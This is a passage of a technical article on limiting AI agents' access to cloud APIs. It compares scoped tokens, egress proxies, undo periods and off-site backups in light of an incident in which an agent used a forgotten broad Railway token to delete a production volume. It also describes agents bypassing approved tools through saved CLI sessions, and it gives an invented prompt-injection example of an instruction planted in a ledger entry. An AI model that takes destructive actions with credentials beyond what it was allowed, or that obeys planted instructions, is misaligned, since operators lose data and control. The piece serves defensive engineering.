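
### What five providers offer

The table shows what Railway and four other providers offered customers in late 2026. GitHub's entry covers its fine-grained personal access tokens. Qovery, like Railway, is a platform for deploying applications.

| Provider | Objects | Operations | Lifetime | Can a token write but not delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
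| Railway, API tokens | An account, a workspace or one environment | No limits | No expiry option listed | No |
| Railway, OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user picks | Viewer, member or admin level | One hour, renewable | Apparently, for some objects at member level |
| Cloudflare | Accounts, domains and, for some products, single items | By product, usually read or write | Optional expiry date | Across products yes, within one product usually not |
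| GitHub | Chosen repositories | Read or write for each area, such as code or administration | Optional expiry date | It can change code but not delete the repository |
| AWS | Single resources, for many actions | Single actions | Minutes to hours for temporary credentials, unlimited for access keys | Yes |
| Qovery | Set by a policy | Single actions | None announced | Yes |

Cloudflare's tokens, which are often cited as a model, mostly limit access by product rather than by action. A token that can edit a domain's DNS records can also delete them. Similarly, Cloudflare's *API tokens* describes tokens for Flagship, its feature-flag service, that cover only selected apps and permit reading, writing or evaluating flags, with no separate permission to delete. There are exceptions, such as a permission introduced in January that allows revoking users' sessions without broader write access to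 an organisation's settings (Cloudflare, 2026).

Tokens scoped by product would have been enough for PocketOS, which needed a token for domains that had no access to volumes. An agent that resizes volumes but must never delete one needs permissions scoped by individual action, as on AWS, where permission for `ec2:ModifyVolume` does not include `ec2:DeleteVolume`.

GitHub's fine-grained tokens separate some destructive actions from ordinary writes, but not all. A token with write access to a repository's contents can't delete the repository, because that requires the administration permission. But an agent that needs the administration permission to change a setting can also delete the repository, and an agent with write access to the contents can delete branches.

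AWS's permissions are fine-grained, but one permission can still cover both routine and destructive changes. In the RDS example, `ModifyDBInstance` can resize a database or erase its automated backups. A policy that permits the action permits both, unless the customer finds a condition that separates them.

Qovery (2026) announced its policy tokens in August, explaining that a role that lets a token modify an environment often lets it delete the environment too. This reasoning also fits Railway well. The customer writes a policy in Rego, a language for access rules, and Qovery evaluates it on every request. The policy resembles a proxy's rule list, but it runs on the provider's side, so it applies wherever somebody uses the token. The customer can still write a bad policy, as with a proxy's deny-list.

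A provider can also add operation scopes to an API that customers already use. Until 2024, DigitalOcean's personal tokens gave either read or full access to everything a team owned. The company then introduced custom scopes for actions such as creating a server or updating a firewall (DigitalOcean, 2024).

### Railway's tokens since April

Railway does not appear to have done the same by late November 2026. It still lists the account, workspace and project tokens from before the PocketOS incident, and customers can limit only which objects those tokens reach. Its *Changelog* headlines from June to mid-November mention API tokens once, and its release list for May includes the undo for volumes but nothing about token permissions. A headline can leave out a small change, but the documentation would probably mention one this useful.

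According to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), workspace admins can now see every workspace token, including who created it and when, and can revoke it. Previously, only a token's creator could see or revoke it. This change makes broad tokens easier to find but doesn't limit what any token can do.

In August, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer called dimau asked for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't delete production data. In the accepted answer, another customer replied that Railway has no such token and recommended instructing the agent to ask before destructive actions, which is the kind of instruction PocketOS had relied on.

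This answer is right about the API tokens but overlooks OAuth. Railway launched its OAuth login in January, three months before the deletion (Railway, 2026). Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels for the workspaces and projects a user selects. A viewer-level token should be close to read-only. To get one, a team would have to register its own OAuth application, which is more work than copying a token from the dashboard.

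OAuth may even separate some deletions from other writes. In the forum case described earlier, a token without an admin scope could create services but not delete them. Railway states on its scopes page that each level matches the corresponding role in the dashboard, but not which levels can delete what. Railway also mentions "a few capability scopes" in its guide for agents without naming them. A team that wants to rely on this separation should first try to delete a throwaway volume with a member-level token.

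Another partial workaround is to create a separate Railway user with few rights. In a thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer said that API tokens should inherit their owner's access, so a token from a user with the "deployer" role should have only that role's permissions. Scytale, a compliance company whose software connects to Railway, also tells customers that the tokens have no permission scopes and inherit their creator's access. But this can't be true of workspace tokens, because Railway's *Access groups* says that a workspace token acts as the workspace itself, and advises customers to treat it as equivalent to admin access. The workaround therefore needs an account token from the limited user.

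### A credential or a route

A scoped token limits what one credential can do wherever it is used, while a proxy limits the requests that take one network route, regardless of their credentials. The table applies this distinction to a team that wants to prevent anyone from deleting a production volume through the provider's API.

| Situation | With a scoped token | With a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the token the team gave it | The provider refuses the deletion | The proxy refuses the deletion |
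| The agent finds a forgotten broad token in the sandbox | The deletion goes through | The proxy refuses the deletion |
| An agent on a laptop outside the network uses the scoped token | The provider refuses the deletion | The proxy never sees the request |
| An agent on the same laptop uses a forgotten broad token | The deletion goes through | The proxy never sees the request |

In the second row, the new token's limits don't help because the old token has its own permissions. At PocketOS, the agent found the token Crane had made for domains, so either measure would have worked. But if Railway had introduced domain-only tokens in March, and Crane had created one without revoking the old token, only the proxy would have stopped the deletion.

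Forgotten tokens turn up in unpredictable places. In 2025, attackers stole the text of support cases that customers had filed with Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) searched the text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all, though it found no suspicious use. A proxy in front of a customer's agents would not have stopped a thief who sent requests from another computer, but a narrow scope would have limited what each token could do.

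Railway had a larger breach in October 2026. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) wrote that an intruder had decrypted stored variables belonging to at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers often keep keys for other services in such variables. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder searched for variables whose names matched keys for AI services, and unauthorised use of the stolen keys cost an estimated US$740,000. A spending limit on each key would have reduced this loss, but a proxy around the customers' agents could not have.

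The only good answer to the fourth row is to revoke the token, which can be slow even in an emergency. In May 2026, a security firm reported that a public code repository contained administrative AWS credentials belonging to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate them.

An agent on a laptop outside the office bypasses a proxy on the office network because it connects directly to the provider. The team can force the laptop's traffic through a company VPN, or run the agent in a local sandbox with its own proxy. The sandbox works on any network, but it covers only the agents that the developer remembers to run inside it.

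### Removing the privilege first

Many security specialists would start with the token. *Claude didn’t go rogue. Permissions did*, from the Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that the model was incidental to the PocketOS deletion, since an inexperienced intern or a tired developer with the same token could have caused the same loss. The Alliance recommends "zero standing privilege", under which an agent holds only the access it is currently using. To delete something, the agent asks for permission, and if a person approves, it gets a short-lived credential for only that object and operation.

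A token limited to certain operations is better than a deny-list where the provider supports it. The provider enforces the limit, so the agent can't avoid it by taking another route, and the team doesn't have to parse requests. However, Railway doesn't issue such tokens. Like Crane, the Alliance overlooks Railway's narrower API tokens, but it is right that Railway's tokens don't limit operations.

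A Railway customer can still follow part of the advice by keeping production tokens out of the agent's environment. When a job needs one, a person can create a project token for that job and delete it afterwards, at which point Railway immediately stops accepting it. An agent with the token can still delete the production volume during the job, but there won't be a working token left in a file three months later. The Alliance also recommends scanning for secrets that an agent could read, which takes little effort and would probably have found Crane's token.

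The Alliance wants approval gates at the platform, and it counts a policy that intercepts calls before they reach the resource as a real control. A forced proxy fits that description, but only for the traffic that passes through it.

### Railway's alternative

Railway has put more effort into undo periods and purpose-built tools for agents than into narrower tokens. Abdelwahab described the aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Since the incident, Railway has extended this approach to other objects. Railway's *Changelog #0303* (August 2026) announced that customers could restore a storage bucket while its deletion was pending.

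Unlike a scoped token or a proxy, an undo period belongs to the object, so it applies regardless of which credential a request carries or which route it takes. It would help in all four rows of the table above. But it doesn't prevent the outage, it expires, and it doesn't cover some operations, such as wiping a volume.

Short-lived tokens are also an improvement. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one that ends up in a log is soon useless. But they don't limit what an agent can do during that hour, and an application with a refresh token can keep getting new ones.

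The purpose-built tools may help most with preventing mistakes. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation for a user to review before deployment. An agent that had only such tools could propose deleting a volume but couldn't delete it alone. Railway's Guardrails feature also lets admins disable certain actions for other members. In April it covered only the creation of public domains and public network connections, but it could in principle be extended to deletions.

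The weak point is that agents often have a second way to reach the API. Railway tells a coding agent on a user's machine to use the command-line tool, which saves a login session on that machine. In September, Railway (2026) announced that the tool could use this login to connect agents to its MCP server. Users don't have to log in again, but a working credential is now within the agent's reach, which the browser login for the MCP server had avoided. An agent that fails with the approved tools could use the saved session to send its own request.

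### Testing the case for a stopgap

The practitioner advised using a proxy until scoped tokens are available. This advice depends on five assumptions, some of which are weaker than they look.

**The provider can't issue a token that is narrow enough.** Whether this assumption holds depends on the agent's job as well as the provider. An agent that works only in staging can use a Railway project token for staging, which can't reach production. An agent that only reads logs may be able to use viewer-level OAuth. The assumption holds for an agent that has to change production, such as one that edits live domains.

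The agent often doesn't need the access. A small company like PocketOS might change its domains only a few times a year, and a person could do that in the dashboard in minutes, without creating a token. The case for giving an agent access is stronger when the job runs every day.

A team can ensure that the proxy intercepts and recognises most destructive API calls, but not destructive changes made through database connections or by code that the agent deploys.

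**Nothing cheaper gives similar protection.** For most teams this is false, because a separate backup is cheaper and covers more kinds of loss.

Abdelwahab wrote in April that tokens should have scopes that match the task, but that none of this work was finished. He gave no date, and Railway still hadn't announced one seven months later. Some providers, such as DigitalOcean and Qovery, have added operation scopes, but a team can't plan around a release that Railway hasn't announced. The team should assume that the proxy may stay for years and decide whether it would still be worth running.

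A team should use the proxy if its agent regularly changes production through an API, the provider has no suitable token, the team controls the agent's network, and a copy of the data already exists elsewhere.

### Why a separate backup should come first

A separate backup is a copy that nobody can delete with the credentials used for production. For a small Postgres database, a nightly job can export the data and upload the file to an account with another provider. After the PocketOS incident, a customer in a forum thread started by sungkhum described adding a ready-made backup template to a project, in addition to Railway's own volume backups.

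The backup protects against losses that the proxy can't detect, including a mistaken `DROP TABLE`, a bug in deployed code or a failure at the provider. If PocketOS had made one every night, it would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months, and wouldn't have depended on Railway to recover its data.

A nightly backup also reduces the value of the proxy. Suppose the chance of a deletion stays at 0.001 a day, as in the earlier illustration, but the backup reduces the cost of a deletion from $200,000 to $10,000, which covers some hours of outage and a day of lost data. The expected loss from deletions then falls from $200 to $10 a day.

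| Measures already in place | Cost of one deletion | Expected loss per day | Wrongly blocked calls per day at which the proxy's benefit is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200 | 13.3 |
| Nightly backup | $10,000 | $10 | 0.7 |

The last column again assumes that each wrongly blocked call costs $15. With the backup in place, the proxy no longer pays for itself if it blocks a legitimate call every day, but it still does if it blocks one a month. These figures leave out the cost of running the proxy, which would probably exceed $10 a day for a team that had to build one.

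For some businesses, losing a day of data is a disaster. A payment company, for example, can't reconstruct a day of transfers from confirmation emails, so it might lose $150,000 even with the backup, and the proxy would keep most of its value. It could also copy changes continuously to reduce the loss to minutes of data, but a copy that repeats every change will also repeat a deletion of rows.

The credential for the second account, which holds the backup, must stay out of the agent's sandbox and the project's variables. Ideally, it should allow adding files but not deleting or overwriting them. Somebody should restore a copy every few months to check that it works and measure how long it takes. The second account also holds a full set of customer data, so it needs the same protection against theft as the first.

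### Applying this to two teams

In most cases, five questions are enough to choose between the proxy and scoped tokens. The table gives the answers for a CI agent that uses one provider without operation scopes, and for a company whose developers run agents on their own laptops.

| Question | CI agent on Railway | Twenty laptops, four providers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the provider's tokens exclude deletion? | No | Yes at some providers |
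| Does the team control the agent's network? | Yes | Only when a laptop is on the company network |
| How many APIs would need a deny-list? | One | Four |
| How predictable are the agent's calls? | Very, since it runs the same jobs | Not very |
| Who else would the proxy affect? | Nobody | Every developer |

A proxy suits a CI agent well if the agent deploys services, edits domains and removes preview environments. A project token reaches only one environment, so it probably can't create and delete others. The agent would then need a workspace token, which gives it the same power as an admin.

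Before building the proxy, the team should see whether it can move the previews to a second workspace. A workspace token can't reach any other workspace, so the agent could clean up previews without being able to touch production. Railway's API tokens allow nothing closer to an operation scope. The team would have to duplicate some configuration, and a second workspace wouldn't help with domain changes, because the live domains belong to the production services.

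If the agent must also change production, the team should run it in a sandbox, keep the production token on the proxy's side, and enforce the five-entry list with a lookup for `environmentDelete`. The agent's jobs are repetitive, so an allow-list of mutations would also be practical. One engineer could be responsible for the whole setup.

**The laptops** are a poor fit for a proxy. The team would have to install its certificate on 20 machines, maintain lists for four APIs and deal with every program that rejects the certificate. The proxy would also decrypt developers' other traffic unless the team limited it to the four providers. A developer who worked without the VPN, for example on a train, would have no protection.

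Scoped tokens are the better first choice here because they work anywhere. The developers can use temporary AWS credentials with no delete permissions, GitHub tokens for chosen repositories, and Cloudflare tokens for a single domain, all with expiry dates. When logging in to Railway's MCP server, each developer can choose to share only non-production projects with the agent.

The command-line session on each laptop remains a problem, because it has all of the developer's access. The team can reduce that access by not making developers admins. Railway's access groups limit which projects a member can reach through the command-line tool, the API and the MCP server. The groups are available only on eligible committed-spend plans, and they don't affect workspace tokens. A smaller customer can instead put production in a workspace that most developers don't belong to.

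If a developer's agent has to change production, it can do so from the CI sandbox, which leaves one route to protect instead of 20.

### Ending the interim period

A team that adopts the proxy as an interim measure should write down who owns it, when to review it and what would allow the team to remove it. The owner updates the deny-list, answers complaints and keeps the proxy running. A review every three months is probably enough. At each review, the owner checks whether the provider has released narrower tokens, how often the proxy blocked legitimate calls, and whether the agent still needs production access. If two or three reviews pass without narrower tokens, the team should either accept the proxy as permanent and budget for it, or consider moving the production database to a provider whose tokens can be limited to specific operations.

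The team can retire the proxy when it has met two conditions:

- It has revoked every broad token.
- A test deletion with the agent's new token fails at the provider.

The first condition is harder to meet because broad tokens can be in several places. On Railway, the team has to check all of these:

| Credential | Where to find and revoke it |
|---|---|
| Workspace tokens | The workspace's settings, where an admin can see them all |
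| Account tokens | Each person's own account settings |
| Project tokens | The settings of each project |
| OAuth grants | Each person's list of connected applications |
| Command-line sessions | Each machine, with `railway logout` |

The first row is the only one an admin can see in one place, so somebody has to ask every colleague about the rest. Revoking an OAuth grant stops refresh tokens immediately, but an access token already in use may keep working for up to an hour.

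Replacing tokens can fail to keep attackers out if even one is missed. After an attack through a compromised software package, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, quickly replaced a large number of tokens for its GitHub workflows. It missed one, and the attackers used it to get into the company's code repositories. The team was working in an emergency and had judged that token's workflow to be unaffected. A team doing a planned search has more time but can make the same mistake, so it is safer to revoke tokens that nobody can explain and see what breaks.

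The test deletion should go directly to the provider, since a test through the proxy would only show that the proxy works:

1. Create a throwaway project with a volume, and put a file on the volume.
2. From a machine outside the sandbox, use the agent's new token to make a harmless change there, such as renaming the volume. The change should succeed.
3. Send `volumeDelete` for that volume with the same token. Railway should refuse it.
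4. Check that the file still exists.
5. Repeat the last two steps for every other operation on the deny-list, with a suitable throwaway object for each.

The harmless change in the second step checks whether the token can reach the throwaway project. Without that check, a failed deletion test could be misleading, because a token limited to another project would fail it even if the token could delete volumes in production. If the agent's token covers only the production project, the team should create a second token with the same permissions for the throwaway project and test that one.

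The team also has to read the whole response, because Railway returns HTTP 200, the usual success code, even when it refuses a GraphQL operation for lack of permission. The refusal appears in a list called `errors`, so a script that checks only the status code would report that the deletion had succeeded. HTTP 400 means that Railway couldn't parse or validate the request, so a test that ends that way hasn't checked permissions.

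### When to keep both

A team that has met both conditions may still want the proxy as a second layer. Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, the design by Silverlock mentioned earlier, makes a detailed case for using more than one layer. It authorises every action against the agent's current task instead of trusting the agent for a whole session.

When a task starts, one component issues a credential that covers only that task and expires by the time it ends. Another component checks each action against the task's permissions. The network and the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, enforce those decisions as two separate layers. Permissions can shrink during the task but never grow. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data may lose the right to contact outside services.

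Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts. The agent reads a ledger entry in which an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the support request because the agent has already read protected data. If the agent tries to connect directly to the same service, the network blocks that too. This is an invented example, not a test, and Cloudflare sells products that could fill several of these roles.

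The two layers are useful because they should fail in different ways. If a bug in the harness lets a request through, the network's rules still apply to it, and a mistake in those rules doesn't give the agent new tools. Silverlock concedes that both layers depend on the same source of policy, so an error there can affect both. The policy source should therefore block everything when it fails.

A scoped token and an egress proxy are separate safeguards, because the provider enforces the token's permissions and the team runs the proxy. They can still fail on the same operations if one engineer configures both from a single list of dangerous operations, since anything missing from the list gets past both. Suppose the token wrongly permits one destructive operation in ten, and the proxy misses one in ten. If the mistakes are independent, about one operation in a hundred gets past both. With a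 shared list, the figure stays near one in ten. Having a second person draw up the proxy's list from the data that needs protecting would reduce the overlap.

Scopes can also fail on the provider's side. According to iTnews, the intruder in the October breach stole a credential that Railway had meant only for build tasks such as uploading container images. An internal system accepted it as a trusted client, which helped the intruder move further in. The credential was Railway's own, not a customer's token, but limits on customer tokens also depend on the server enforcing them.

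The Agent Access Model also ties each token to a secret key that the harness holds, so a stolen token is useless alone. With every request, the harness signs a proof using a standard called DPoP. The proof covers the HTTP method and the address but not the body, so on Railway's GraphQL API the same proof would fit both a domain change and a volume deletion. The team still needs an operation scope or a proxy to tell the two requests apart.

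The proxy is worth keeping when the agent reads text from strangers, when other people's credentials might end up in its sandbox, or when its token can't allow an operation it needs without also allowing a dangerous one. Examples of the last case are a Cloudflare token that can edit DNS records and an AWS policy that permits `ModifyDBInstance`. In the AWS case, a proxy with rules for request arguments could let the agent resize the database but block a request that sets the backup retention to zero.

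The case for a proxy is weaker when an agent does one narrow job with a well-scoped, short-lived token in a clean container, because the proxy would rarely have anything to block. A proxy that adds the real tokens to requests also creates a risk, since anyone who breaks into it gets every token it stores. A team that keeps the proxy as a second layer should therefore replace the broad tokens stored there with scoped ones as each provider makes them available.
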